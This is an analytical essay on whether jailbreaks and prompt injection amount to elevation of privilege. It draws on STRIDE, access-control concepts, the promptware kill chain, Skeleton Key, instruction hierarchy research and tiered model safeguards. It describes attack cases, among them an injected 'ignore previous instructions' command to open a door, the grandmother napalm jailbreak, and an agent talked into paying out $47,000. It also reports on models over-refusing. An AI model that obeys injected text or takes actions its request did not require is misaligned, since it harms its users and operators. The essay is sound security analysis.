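# Do jailbreaks and prompt injection count as elevation of privilege?

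## What elevation of privilege means, and what the two attacks do

In computer security, elevation of privilege, also called privilege escalation, means gaining the ability to do something one isn't authorized to do. An ordinary employee who finds a way to run commands as the system administrator has elevated their privilege, and so has a stranger on the internet who gets a company's server to run their code. The term developed around operating systems and servers, long before anyone attacked language models with prompts.

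A jailbreak is input that makes a language model produce or do what its safety training or filters should have stopped. Prompt injection is input that makes a model follow instructions its operator or user did not intend. In both cases, someone gets a system to do something its makers tried to prevent, which sounds like elevation of privilege. Whether either attack qualifies depends on what counts as a privilege and who held which privileges before the attack.

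### STRIDE

Elevation of privilege is the E in STRIDE, a list of six kinds of threat that engineers go through when they ask what could go wrong with a design. Kohnfelder and Garg (1999), in *The threats to our products*, introduced the list to Microsoft's product teams. Their paper ran in an internal journal, and outsiders could not read it for more than a decade, according to Shostack + Associates' *20 Years of STRIDE*. Each threat violates one property that a secure system should have, a pairing that Hernan, Lambert and colleagues, in *Threat Modeling*, spelled out. Shostack (2007), in *STRIDE chart*, added the short definitions and examples that Microsoft used to teach its developers:

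| Threat | Property it violates | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication | Someone impersonates another person or thing | Posing as microsoft.com |
| Tampering | Integrity | Someone modifies data or code | Altering a packet as it crosses a network |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | Someone denies having done something | "I didn't send that email" |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | Information reaches someone with no authorization to see it | Publishing a customer list on a website |
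| Denial of service | Availability | Users lose service, or get worse service | Crashing a website |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorization | Someone gains capabilities without proper authorization | A remote internet user running commands; a limited user becoming administrator |

Microsoft's documents contain a strong and a weak form of the last definition. In the strong form, from 1999, an unprivileged user gains enough access to compromise or destroy the entire system. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Tool threats* still has nearly that wording. Shostack's chart has the weak form, in which gaining any capability without proper authorization is enough. Microsoft's severity rules for Windows also use the weak form, and count a user who merely acquires another user's rights as having elevated their privilege. The weak form is a better test for the two attacks, because very few attacks on a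 chatbot destroy a whole system and the strong form would therefore settle the question too easily.

Three of Kohnfelder and Garg's own judgments are relevant to language models, and they don't all support the same answer. The Windows 95 and 98 family ran everything in privileged mode, with no lesser mode for ordinary users. They concluded that elevation of privilege is impossible on such a system, because everyone already has full privileges.

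They did count the case of a server that performs privileged operations for an unauthorized user because it neglected to take on that user's limited identity first. The user never becomes anyone else, yet the server's mistake has effectively raised their privilege. (Such a server is a confused deputy, a program with legitimate authority that someone without that authority tricks into using it for them.)

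But they left out the administrator who opens a document from an untrusted source while logged in with full rights. They called that "privilege misuse" and put it among the problems that software alone cannot completely address, outside the six categories. A model that reads a stranger's document while holding its owner's permissions is a bit like both the careless server and the careless administrator, so it is unclear from the founding text whether an attack through that document counts as elevation of privilege.

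### Privileges and boundaries

One definition of *privilege* in the glossary of NIST, the American standards institute, is "the authorized behavior of a subject". A note there adds that an authority defines privileges and embodies them in policy or rules. One of the glossary's definitions of authorization is the right or permission a system entity has to access a system resource. Privileges therefore depend on someone having decided who may do what. Without such a decision, an attacker may still do a lot of harm, but it is hard to say that they exceeded their privileges.

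The system also has to enforce the decision, which it does at a security boundary. In its servicing criteria for Windows, Microsoft defines a security boundary as a logical separation between the code and data of more trusted parts of a system and those of less trusted parts. *Why do we call them trust boundaries?*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog, notes that threat modellers more often write "trust boundary". The standard example is the boundary between the kernel, the core of the operating system, and the ordinary programs that run on top of it. Another boundary separates each user's data from other users' data.

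The Windows document lists the boundaries that Microsoft intends to defend with security updates, and Microsoft treats nothing as a boundary by default. The step from administrator to kernel is not a boundary, because administrators already control the machine and can switch off its protections. User Account Control, which asks for an administrator's consent before system-wide changes, is not one either. Microsoft classes it as defence in depth, a safeguard that adds security but may have limitations by design, and by default does not patch a flaw that only gets around it. A security boundary, then, is a separation between parties or components that the system's developer promises to enforce, so that crossing it is a vulnerability.

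Crossings come in two directions. The software-security foundation OWASP, in OWASP's *Testing for Privilege escalation (OTG-AUTHZ-003)*, reserves "vertical" escalation for reaching what more privileged accounts may reach, and "horizontal" escalation for reaching what belongs to an account of the same rank. PortSwigger's *Access control vulnerabilities and privilege escalation* has an everyday case of each:

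- Vertical: a website shows the link to its administration page only to administrators, but never checks who is asking for the page. An ordinary user types the address and can now delete other people's accounts.
- Horizontal: an employee's account page has an identification number in its address. The employee changes the number and reads a colleague's records. They are still an ordinary employee, with no new rank, but they are reading something they had no right to read.

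### What the attacks do to a model

A language model takes in text and continues it. An application that calls the model combines the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's message and any documents it has fetched into a single sequence, called the context window. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action*, trace prompt injection to this arrangement. Instructions and data are mixed together with no cryptographic mechanism to separate them, and the model resolves conflicts between instructions by habits it learned in training, not by a hard rule. Developers mark the source of each passage, but the markers are part of the same sequence, and the model has to have learned to respect them.

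Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form ends up as part of a database command. Shostack (2026), in *PHANTOM-B*, describes the fault common to both as input confused with code. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data separately. Models have no separate channel for data, which is why Shostack considers prompt injection currently unsolvable.

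In direct prompt injection, the attacker types instructions to the model, which might redirect an application to a different task or get it to reveal its hidden system prompt. In indirect prompt injection, the instructions are in content that the model reads, such as a web page or an email, so the attacker doesn't have to interact with the model at all. Shostack's own website has a harmless example, a comment instructing any language model that summarizes the page to include a sentence praising his training courses.

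The consequences are more serious when the model is part of an agent, meaning a language model connected to tools that it can call. A tool is a function outside the model, such as one that reads a file, sends mail or runs a command. The agent works in a loop. It interprets the request, plans the steps and calls a tool. The result goes back into the context window, and the model uses it to decide on the next call. So a poisoned email that the agent opens at step two can determine what it does at step three. Zhang and colleagues add that agents frequently run with automatic approvals, which leaves no person to notice the attack.

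Zhang and colleagues distinguish jailbreaks from prompt injection by their aim: prompt injection hijacks the task, while a jailbreak gets past the safety guardrails to content that violates policy. Usage in the field is looser. Shostack's discussion of prompt injection includes a well-known trick in which the user claims that their grandmother used to teach them how to make napalm. The trick is meant to overcome the model's safety instructions, so it is a jailbreak by the definitions used here.

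Either attack can occur without the other. Suppose someone downloads an openly available model, runs it on their own computer with no system prompt or documents, and uses the grandmother story to get a napalm recipe from it. That is a jailbreak without an injection, because the same person is the only operator and the only user, and the model is doing what that person intends. If a summarizing model obeys the comment on Shostack's website, the reader gets an advertisement they didn't ask for. That is an injection without a jailbreak, because safety training doesn't forbid praising a training course, so there was no refusal to get past. The attacks often occur together, because an injected instruction may call for something the model ought to refuse. Each then has to be classified separately, and one may count as elevation of privilege even if the other doesn't.

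### Four questions

OWASP's account of escalation already contains a method. The degree of escalation, it explains, depends on which privileges the attacker has authorization to hold and which ones a successful exploit would yield. That is a comparison between before and after, and it makes no sense until someone has said whose before and after it is. The boundary supplies the remaining piece. This gives four questions to put to any supposed elevation of privilege:

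1. Who is the attacker?
2. What did they have authorization to do before the attack?
3. What can they do afterwards?
4. What enforced the difference, or was supposed to?

The questions are easy to answer for the employee who altered the web address. The attacker is the employee, who could read their own records before and can read a colleague's afterwards. The application should have checked whose records they were. On Windows 98, the fourth question has no answer, because nothing in the system separated an ordinary user from a powerful one.

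With language models, the first question needs care because the person typing may be the victim. Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, built a smart-home agent that serves an owner and guests. It can pass on messages and open the front door, but guests have no permission to open the door. In one test, they took the owner's request to read the guests' recent messages and appended an attacker's text telling the agent to ignore its previous instructions and open the door. They report that the attack remained highly feasible against a model whose developers had fine-tuned it to resist injection. Here the attacker is the guest, who was not allowed to open the door before and can get it open afterwards. The fourth answer is awkward because the barrier between the guest and the door in that test was the model's training.

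Ji and colleagues define escalation differently. For a user's request *q*, let *T_q* be the smallest set of actions that would fulfil it. An agent escalates its privilege whenever it takes an action *τ* ∉ *T_q*, that is, any action the request did not require. This definition turns the principle of least privilege into a test and usefully covers many attacks. But it compares what the agent did with what the user needed, without taking the attacker's own powers into account.

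Ji and colleagues' definition and the four questions can give different results in both directions. Suppose the injected text only makes the agent leave a message, which the guest could have left anyway. The definition counts this as an escalation because the owner's request did not require it, although the guest has gained nothing. Now suppose a guest asks the agent to open the front door, and it does. This is a very clear case of elevation, but the definition, read literally, does not count it, because opening the door is exactly what the guest's request required. Ji and colleagues clearly mean to include such cases, since they list malicious users among their attackers. They also concede that nobody usually knows *T_q* in advance. The definition is a sensible target for designing defences, but the four questions are better for deciding whether somebody has gained a power they lacked.

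### What hangs on the label

Classifying a flaw as elevation of privilege can affect how a vendor handles it. For Windows, Microsoft first considers whether a reported flaw violates the goal or intent of a security boundary or security feature, and then whether it is severe enough. If either answer is no, Microsoft by default doesn't issue a security update and only considers a fix for a later version. The category also affects the severity rating. Microsoft's Windows rules do not let its staff rate an elevation of privilege below "Important" merely because the victim had to click on something.

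The label also affects who has to fix the problem. Kohnfelder and Garg held that desktop applications could not suffer elevation of privilege because the operating system distinguished privileged users from unprivileged ones, though a sloppy application could enable an attack on the operating system. The equivalent split today is between the company that trained a model and the developer who built an agent on it. Only the company can retrain the model if a trained refusal failed, while the developer can immediately remove a permission the agent never needed.

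The label may also affect which defence an engineer chooses. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Again, STRIDE*, a 2007 blog post, says that each of the six categories has its own set of mitigations, so an engineer who has classified a threat should know how to treat it. The post also warns that the categories overlap heavily and that STRIDE is not a rigorous classification. Hernan and colleagues, discussing an attack that they could have classified as either tampering or denial of service, told readers not to get too hung up on terminology. That is good advice when both labels lead to the same fix, but here they may not. An engineer who regards a malicious email as bad content will try to make the agent ignore it through training or filtering, whereas one who regards it as elevation of privilege will look for a check outside the model, so that the agent cannot send mail on a stranger's instructions,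 however persuasive the email is.

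## Does getting past a model's refusals cross a privilege boundary?

A user who gets a napalm recipe out of a chatbot obtains something its developer tried to withhold. The user has gained a privilege if refusals limit what users are allowed to do. If refusals only limit what the model will do, the user has bypassed a safeguard, and calling this "elevation of privilege" is figurative.

### Privilege as willingness

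Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, argue that jailbreaking is privilege escalation. A kill chain is a list of the stages an intruder goes through between getting in and doing damage. Lockheed Martin, the defence company, published one for network attacks in 2011. Brodt and colleagues think prompt injection has developed into a form of malware, which they call promptware, and they give it seven stages:

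1. Initial access: the attacker's text gets into the model's context window, through prompt injection.
2. Privilege escalation: a jailbreak gets the model to do what it would otherwise refuse.
3. Reconnaissance: the injected prompt makes the model find out which data and tools are within reach.
4. Persistence: the instructions survive in the model's long-term memory or in documents that it will read again.
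5. Command and control: the attacker sends the compromised application new instructions.
6. Lateral movement: the attack spreads to other agents, users or applications.
7. Actions on objective: the attacker steals data, moves money or runs code.

In the second stage of a network attack, an intruder who got in as a low-ranking user becomes an administrator. Brodt and colleagues concede that a language model has no user accounts or administrator access in the conventional sense, so they define privilege as the model's willingness to use capabilities that it was trained to withhold or that its system prompt tells it not to use. They call the gap between what the model can do and what it will do a privilege boundary, which a jailbreak gets around.

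Comparing a jailbreak to privilege escalation is reasonable if you look at the sequence of an attack. An attacker who has planted text in someone's inbox has achieved very little if the email assistant reads it and refuses to act on it. A jailbreak gives that text some control over what the assistant does next, much as becoming administrator gives an intruder control on a network. Jailbreaking also fits the weak definition of elevation of privilege, which is any unauthorized gain in capability, because a developer's usage policy sets what people may do with the model, and training turns part of that policy into refusals.

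I see the main difficulty in whose privilege has increased.

A privilege normally belongs to a user or a program, whereas willingness belongs to the model. Brodt and colleagues give cursing as an example of a withheld ability. By their definition, a customer who gets a shop's chatbot to swear has escalated their privileges, though it is hard to name any right the customer has gained. Models also refuse harmless questions by mistake. Someone who rewords such a question and gets an answer has also increased the model's willingness, even though the developer would have wanted the question answered. To tell these cases from serious ones, we need to know what the user was entitled to, which can't be determined from the model's willingness.

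Brodt and colleagues offer their chain of stages as "a tool for structured thinking, not a rigid taxonomy", and they allow for attackers who skip stages.

### What the 36 cases contain

To show that the chain describes real attacks, Brodt and colleagues reviewed 36 incidents and studies from February 2023 to January 2026 and recorded which stages each one reached. They give three different totals for the attacks that reached four or more stages. The abstract has at least 21 and the introduction at least 15, while their tally by period adds up to 22:

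| Period | Cases | Four stages | Five stages | Four or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2024 | 12 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| 2025–26 | 21 | 9 | 6 | 15 |
| Total | 36 | 13 | 9 | 22 |

Counting the cases in the paper's list of incidents also gives 22. The introduction's 15 matches the figure for 2025–26 alone. The abstract's 21 may come from a mistake about 2024, because the main text lists two five-stage attacks from that year and the tally lists three. No attack got beyond five stages. The discrepancy is small, and all of the counts show a trend towards longer attacks.

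Of the 36 cases, 33 have an entry under privilege escalation, but only three of those entries describe a jailbreak in the sense of getting past a refusal. Ten describe instruction overrides, in which the attacker's text displaced the model's existing instructions. (Whether those instructions have ranks is a separate question.) Twelve describe "control bypasses", and the other eight are a mixture that includes getting around a request for approval and triggering a tool automatically. Of the 22 longer attacks, only two used a jailbreak to get past a refusal.

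So attackers did overcome barriers to reach other people's data and machines, but those barriers were seldom refusals. This only weakly supports equating the escalation stage with jailbreaking. Brodt and colleagues also judge that early attacks aimed only at producing forbidden text, such as bomb-making instructions, had limited security impact, because people could generally find the same information elsewhere.

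### The case against a boundary

Microsoft made most of the opposing case in June 2024, in *Mitigating Skeleton Key, a new type of generative AI jailbreak technique*. Skeleton Key was an unusually thorough jailbreak. Microsoft tested it on a range of models in April and May 2024, and seven of them, from six companies, complied fully with requests on subjects that included explosives, bioweapons and self-harm. If a model's willingness to comply is a privilege, an attack that removes nearly all of its refusals should be among the clearest cases of escalation.

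Microsoft drew a much narrower conclusion. The attacker must already have legitimate access to the model. The jailbreak gets the model to do more of what it can already do with the user's credentials but would otherwise refuse. It does not by itself let the attacker read another user's data, take control of the system or extract data from it.

The post doesn't discuss elevation of privilege by name, but it describes a jailbreak in almost the same way as Brodt and colleagues do, with the opposite implication. Its mention of credentials is important because a user's credentials determine what the model can do for that user, and Skeleton Key leaves them unchanged.

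Microsoft made the same distinction in later publicity. Ho wrote for the company in December 2024, in *Safeguarding AI against 'jailbreaks' and other prompt attacks*, that indirect attacks carry a greater risk than jailbreaks because they can give outsiders unauthorized access to privileged information. Ho's examples are a jailbreak that makes a customer-service tool produce offensive content and an indirect attack that makes an email assistant reveal confidential data.

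Spelled out, the case against a boundary has three premises:

- The user gains no data or rights that belong to anyone else.
- The model has no account or authority that the user could borrow.
- A refusal is a learned tendency, and no separate component enforces it.

### Does the user gain anyone else's data or rights?

Getting past a plain chatbot's refusals does not cross a privilege boundary. The answer the user gets comes from the same trained model that every other user talks to, and nobody else's files are involved.

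But elevation of privilege doesn't require harming another user. Ho recalls that the word "jailbreak" comes from smartphones, where it described owners removing the manufacturer's restrictions from their phones. They typically did this by exploiting a flaw in the operating system to get administrator rights. Security engineers would still call this privilege escalation, even though the owners took nobody's data.

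A phone has a higher privilege level to reach, and a chatbot usually doesn't. The phone's operating system grants administrator rights to some programs and denies them to others, whereas a developer who trains a chatbot to refuse napalm recipes generally refuses them to all its customers. A user who extracts a recipe therefore hasn't gained a privilege that any other customer has. They have broken a rule about content, which may still be a serious matter.

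A refusal sometimes protects something that belongs to somebody else. In *Guarding the Guardrails*, Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025) had 48 master's students attack a small language model in two-hour sessions. One task was to extract a word that the system prompt told the model to keep secret. A student who succeeded had taken something from the operator, which in STRIDE is primarily information disclosure. This matters only if the operator had reason to keep the secret. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, does not regard the extraction of its system prompts as a cybersecurity risk and publishes them itself.

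### Does the model have any authority to borrow?

The lack of an account doesn't rule out elevation of privilege. Kohnfelder and Garg counted the careless server as a case of elevation, although its user only used the server's authority and never took on another identity.

A chatbot without tools has no such authority, since it can write text but can't open a file. Someone who runs an openly available model on their own computer can retrain it until it no longer refuses, so like the Windows 98 user, they already have every privilege.

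The premise fails once the model has tools. Brodt and colleagues report that in November 2024 an attacker persuaded Freysa, an AI agent that controlled a cryptocurrency wallet, to hand over $47,000 that the attacker had no power to move. This looks much more like the careless server than the napalm recipe.

Even so, the gain came from the agent's control of the wallet. Suppose a second agent controlled a similar wallet and paid anyone who asked. A stranger who took the money would have exceeded their rights just as much, without having to get past a refusal. So jailbreaking an agent can be a way to elevate privilege, but whether someone has elevated privilege doesn't depend on whether they used a jailbreak.

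### Does anything enforce a refusal?

The premise is correct if we consider only the trained model. The same network that produces the refusal would also produce the forbidden answer, and no boundary separates the two.

Commercial products often have safeguards outside the main model. In the Skeleton Key post, Microsoft recommended filters on the model's input and output, and abuse monitoring by a separate AI system that malicious instructions to the main model would not influence. A jailbreak of such a product has to get past components whose only function is to enforce the rules.

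These filters still work differently from an access check. When a website checks whether a visitor is an administrator, it consults a record that the visitor can't edit. A prompt filter estimates whether a prompt is harmful, and much of its evidence is the text of the prompt, which the attacker wrote.

Filters and refusals also fail fairly often, which matters, but failure alone doesn't disqualify a boundary. Attackers sometimes get through the boundary around the Windows kernel. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that one of Anthropic's models took 31 minutes to write an exploit for a known flaw in that kernel. The kernel is still considered to have a boundary. Microsoft treats the flaw as a departure from the design and issues a patch that closes that way through.

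Jailbreaks are generally harder to fix than software vulnerabilities. Brodt and colleagues observe that any particular jailbreak becomes less effective as vendors update their models, but the underlying weakness remains. They discuss five kinds of defence against the escalation stage and classify all of them as reducing the likelihood of success rather than preventing it. They do classify running an agent's actions in an isolated environment as prevention. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic says that it is probably impossible to make any model fully robust to jailbreaks, and that software vulnerabilities are generally easier to find and patch.

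Whether the developer promises to enforce the separation is a better test than the failure rate. A developer who says in advance that some jailbreaks will work is promising only to try hard, which is closer to Microsoft's position on User Account Control. Anthropic also uses Microsoft's term, "defense in depth", for its combination of safeguards.

But some developers now respond to jailbreaks much as software companies respond to vulnerabilities. Anthropic has opened a programme for researchers to report jailbreaks, is setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock, and has committed to start deploying mitigations as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe class. This commitment is somewhat like Microsoft's promise for Windows, but it depends on how much harm the jailbreak could do, not on whether anyone crossed a boundary.

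Getting past an ordinary refusal, then, does not cross a privilege boundary, because the rule applies to all users alike and there is no higher privilege for the jailbreaker to gain. The lack of a victim and the lack of an account, which supporters of this view might also cite, are weak evidence for it.

### Prompts that only pretend

Jailbreak researchers also use the term "privilege escalation" in a sense that is easy to confuse with the security one. Giarrusso and colleagues sorted jailbreak techniques into seven families by how they work on the model, and called one of them privilege escalation. It consists of prompts that falsely claim some special status, such as that the user is an administrator.

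The label describes the pretence in the prompt. Giarrusso and colleagues used their families to annotate 1,364 adversarial conversations, and a prompt belongs to this family whether or not it works. Even when it works, the user still has the same account, and the model has no administrator mode to enter. In STRIDE's terms, the pretence is closer to spoofing.

An attack can involve both a false claim of privilege and a real gain in privilege. Brodt and colleagues report that the attacker in the Freysa case posed as an administrator. Giarrusso and colleagues' scheme would count the pose as privilege escalation even if Freysa had refused to pay. In the security sense, only the transfer of the money could qualify. A statistic about how often "privilege escalation" works against language models may therefore measure how often a style of prompt succeeds, without showing whether anyone's permissions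 changed.

### When some customers may have the answer

The argument that refusals apply to everyone alike has weakened in 2026 because some developers now sell the same model with different safeguards to different customers.

Anthropic released two models on June 9. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* describes them as the same underlying model, with the safeguards lifted in some areas for Mythos 5. Anyone could use Fable 5, while Mythos 5 went to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. The two cost the same, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026), so a customer could not get Mythos 5's additional abilities just by paying more.

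The successors, released in September, keep this arrangement. eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026) describes one model with two sets of safeguards, the more permissive of which is for approved work in cybersecurity and the life sciences. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5.1 & Mythos 5.1* reports that organizations get access to Mythos 5.1 through two verification programmes.

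Two different mechanisms separate the tiers. Anthropic vets organizations and decides which of them may use Mythos. This is ordinary access control, and no prompt typed into Fable changes the decision. On Fable, the main barrier is a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that examine requests and outputs. If a classifier on Fable 5 detects a potentially dangerous request, the system sends it to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and tells the user. Help Net Security reports that this happens in less than 5% of sessions on average. Fable's training to decline dangerous requests and later monitoring for misuse add further protection.

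The system is meant to answer certain requests only for users Anthropic has vetted, and to answer all other requests for anyone. Anthropic can check its records to see whether it has vetted a user, but it relies on classifiers to estimate whether a request is restricted. A jailbreak gets a restricted request treated as an unrestricted one, so a user who is still unvetted receives an answer reserved for vetted users.

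The four questions have much clearer answers here than for the napalm recipe. The attacker is an ordinary Fable customer who could already use the model for everything outside the reserved set. The attack gives them at least some of what vetted customers get, which the classifiers and the model's training were supposed to prevent. In OWASP's terms, this is vertical escalation.

Anthropic calls such attacks jailbreaks or bypasses. It doesn't claim that they amount to elevation of privilege, which is an inference from how the tiers work. But its explanation of the classifiers comes close to describing authorization. Some activities, such as developing exploits, are routine for security professionals and dangerous in other hands. Anthropic writes that the legitimate cases differ in "who is doing the work, and under what authorization?" It expects to block these activities on Fable 5 until it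 has better controls to limit access to "known good actors", so the classifier is a substitute for an identity check that Anthropic would like to have.

It doesn't follow that every jailbreak of Fable is an elevation of privilege. Anthropic divides requests related to cybersecurity into four categories, and they lead to different results:

| Category | Examples | Treatment on Fable 5 | Does a jailbreak raise the user's privilege? |
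|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Intended to block all | Only if vetted customers may do it |
| High-risk dual use | Exploit development, penetration testing | Blocked until access controls improve | Yes |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools already find | Many allowed, many blocked as a precaution | No |
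| Benign use | Debugging, installing patches | Blocked only by mistake | No |

The "yes" assumes that vetted customers may do with Mythos what Anthropic blocks on Fable, which appears to be the purpose of lifting the safeguards. For prohibited uses, the answer depends on whether any customer is allowed them. If none is, the case is the same as the napalm recipe. The low-risk requests mostly fall within what Anthropic calls a safety margin, probably harmless requests that the classifiers block to miss fewer harmful ones. Someone who gets such a request answered has avoided a precaution but hasn't acquired another customer's rights.

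### The Amazon report

A jailbreak of Fable 5 had large consequences within days of the release. Researchers at Amazon got the model to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that demonstrated how to exploit one. The US government learned of their report and on June 12 imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from both models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on June 30.

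Anthropic said the jailbreak had not exposed any abilities unique to Mythos. In its tests, less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. It considered the work routine defence within the safety margin. It still trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests than before.

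Most of what the researchers obtained was low-risk under Anthropic's categories, so it would not count as elevation of privilege. The exploit demonstration is harder to classify because Anthropic lists exploit development as high-risk. If ordinary customers are not allowed to get exploit code from Fable, the researchers got something they had no right to, even though a weaker model would have given them the same code, just as an employee who reads a confidential file exceeds their access even if a newspaper has already printed the contents.

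Anthropic measures jailbreaks differently. Its draft severity scale has five levels, from 0 to 4, and scores how much a jailbreak lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily they could find it. If the first score is zero, the jailbreak is rated "informational", whatever rule it broke.

Its worked example is Log4Shell, a vulnerability that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find Log4Shell then, assuming no other tool could, would get a higher rating. The same jailbreak would rate zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. This is a sensible way to decide which reports are urgent, but it measures added danger, not whether a boundary was crossed.

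The set of reserved requests changes in a similar way. Anthropic classifies finding a vulnerability as high-risk if other widely available models could not easily find it, and as low-risk if they could. A competitor's new release can therefore turn a reserved ability into one that ordinary customers are allowed to use. This is unusual for a privilege, but the ability can still count as one, because whoever defines privileges can also redefine them. The same jailbreak may then be an elevation of privilege one month and not the next.

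OpenAI also has access tiers. Axios reported in June that OpenAI gave unrestricted access to its cyber-capable models only to vetted security researchers, government partners and corporate partners, and it also restricts the cyber functions of its newer GPT-6 Astra. Whether a jailbreak could elevate a public user's privileges depends on how OpenAI separates the tiers. If the public model has the same abilities behind refusals and filters, the reasoning about Fable applies here too. If the public model never had those abilities, a jailbreak couldn't give the user access to them.

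## Are system, user and tool instructions privilege levels?

The instruction overrides among Brodt and colleagues' incidents can be escalations only if some instructions outrank others. Developers rank the system prompt highest, then the user's messages, then text from tools. An attacker here has a higher rank to reach, unlike the user who wanted the napalm recipe, because an application's developer can give the model instructions that users have no right to change.

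### How a message gets its rank

Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI proposed this ranking in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024). They argued that jailbreaks, prompt injection and system prompt extraction all happen because models often gave text from strangers the same priority as text from the developer. They compared this to an operating system that runs every instruction in kernel mode, so that even an outsider's code can reach private data and functions. Operating system designers dealt with this by introducing privilege levels, and Wallace and colleagues wanted to do the same for instructions to models.

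An application sends the model a list of messages, each with a role, such as "user" or "tool", that determines its rank. According to OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document describing how the company wants its models to behave, the application always sets the role and the model never does. The markers in the context window then show the model each message's role. If a user falsely types "I am the administrator", the message still has the user role.

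In the 2024 paper, the system message came from the application's developer. OpenAI has since reserved system messages for itself and added a developer role below them, so what people call an application's system prompt may now be a developer message. The October 2025 edition of the Model Spec gave the roles these powers:

| Role | Who writes the text | Authority |
|---|---|---|
| System | OpenAI | Overrides developers and users |
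| Developer | Whoever builds the application | Overrides users |
| User | Whoever uses the application | Overrides OpenAI's adjustable defaults |
| Tool | A web page, file, program or other outside source | None, unless a higher-ranked instruction delegates some |

"Root" rules rank above all four. They come only from the Model Spec, and no message can override them. Researchers still use the simpler three-level order in tests. For example, *Language Shapes Instruction Hierarchy Compliance in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) applies it to conflicts between instructions in six languages.

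### How a model learns the ranking

Wallace and colleagues made two kinds of training example to teach a model to respect the markers. For compatible instructions, they split a request such as "write a 20 line poem in spanish" into pieces and spread them over different roles. The model learned to respond as if the whole request had been in the system message.

For conflicting instructions, Wallace and colleagues trained the model to answer as if it had not seen the lower-ranked one. In one example, the system message contains an instruction to list the main verbs in a text. The text contains a statement that the model is now a greeting bot and an instruction to output "Howdy, partner!" The correct answer is "are, output", the main verbs in that text. They treated every instruction on a web page as conflicting, regardless of its content.

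They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on these examples and reported that its defence against system prompt extraction improved by 63%. Its resistance to jailbreaks rose by more than 30%, although the training data contained no jailbreaks. The second result is odd because they tested the jailbreaks in the system message, which has the highest rank, so it is hard to attribute the improvement to the ranking itself. They also note that jailbreaks often don't conflict with any earlier instruction, so the ranking often doesn't apply to them.

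Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, trained a model with reinforcement learning, which rewards good responses. In each task, a higher-ranked message sets a simple rule, such as that the reply must be valid JSON (a standard data format). A second model writes a lower-ranked message meant to make the first model break the rule, then tests and revises it. A short program checks whether the reply follows the rule.

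OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) explains that the tasks are simple because a model may fail to follow a complicated instruction even when it judges correctly whose instructions take priority. Models can also learn to refuse everything, which protects a password but makes them useless for other tasks. Guo and colleagues therefore included harmless requests that only look forbidden, and counted refusing them as a failure.

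### When two instructions conflict

Guo and colleagues state the intended behaviour as a procedure. Let *B_0* be the set of all possible responses, and let *C_i* be the responses that would satisfy role *i*, starting with the highest role. At each step:

- *B_i* = *B_(i−1)* ∩ *C_i*, if at least one response is in both sets.
- *B_i* = *B_(i−1)*, if no response is in both.

Each role can narrow down what the roles above it have left open. If it requests something they have ruled out, that request is disregarded.

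OpenAI gives the example of a maths tutor. The developer tells the model to help without giving away the answer, but the student asks it to solve *x*² + 2*x* + 1 = 0 and just give the answer. No response can satisfy both, so the model should set aside the student's request and offer a hint, such as how to factor the left-hand side. If it replies "*x* = −1", it has let the user's message override the developer's restriction. If the student had instead asked for help in Spanish, the model could follow both instructions by giving its hint in Spanish.

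The procedure only resolves conflicts between instructions, which leaves a gap that matters for prompt injection. Wallace and colleagues describe an email assistant whose user asks it to read the latest message, which contains an order to forward the entire inbox to a stranger. The assistant can do both, so the instructions don't conflict unless the user's request implicitly rules out forwarding. If it doesn't, the procedure alone would have the assistant follow the order in the message.

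The Model Spec closes this gap by giving text from tools no authority by default, so the order to forward the inbox doesn't count even if it is compatible with everything the user asked. This rule is closer to a privilege than a ranking is, because a privilege determines what someone may do even when nobody has objected, while a ranking only settles disagreements.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models now

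OpenAI revised the Model Spec on October 29, 2026. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that the company reorganized it around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), OpenAI sets the limits, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model within both. The blogger thezvi compared the editions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the chain of command fundamentally unchanged. However, the rule on controlling side effects moved from root level to user level, where users can explicitly override it.

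Anthropic says its Claude models should take into account the wishes of their "principals", who are Anthropic itself, the operators who build on its models, and the end users. A stranger's web page is not a principal. But Anthropic relies less on fixed rules than OpenAI does, and its *Claude's Constitution* (2026) mostly sets out factors for Claude to weigh in reaching "holistic judgments". This makes it harder to say what a user of Claude was authorized to do before an attack, because the answer may depend on the circumstances as well as on who gave which instruction.

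### How reliably models keep to the ranking

McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026), in *IH-Benchmark*, ran 2,323 conflicts on 32 model configurations, five times each. In some, the user asked for something that the system prompt prohibited. In the rest, a tool returned text containing an instruction that the user had not given. The models kept to the higher-ranked instruction in 84.6% of the first kind on average and 69.6% of the second. The spread between models was very wide:

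| Model | System over user | User over tool |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 98.3% | 97.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1% | 100.0% |
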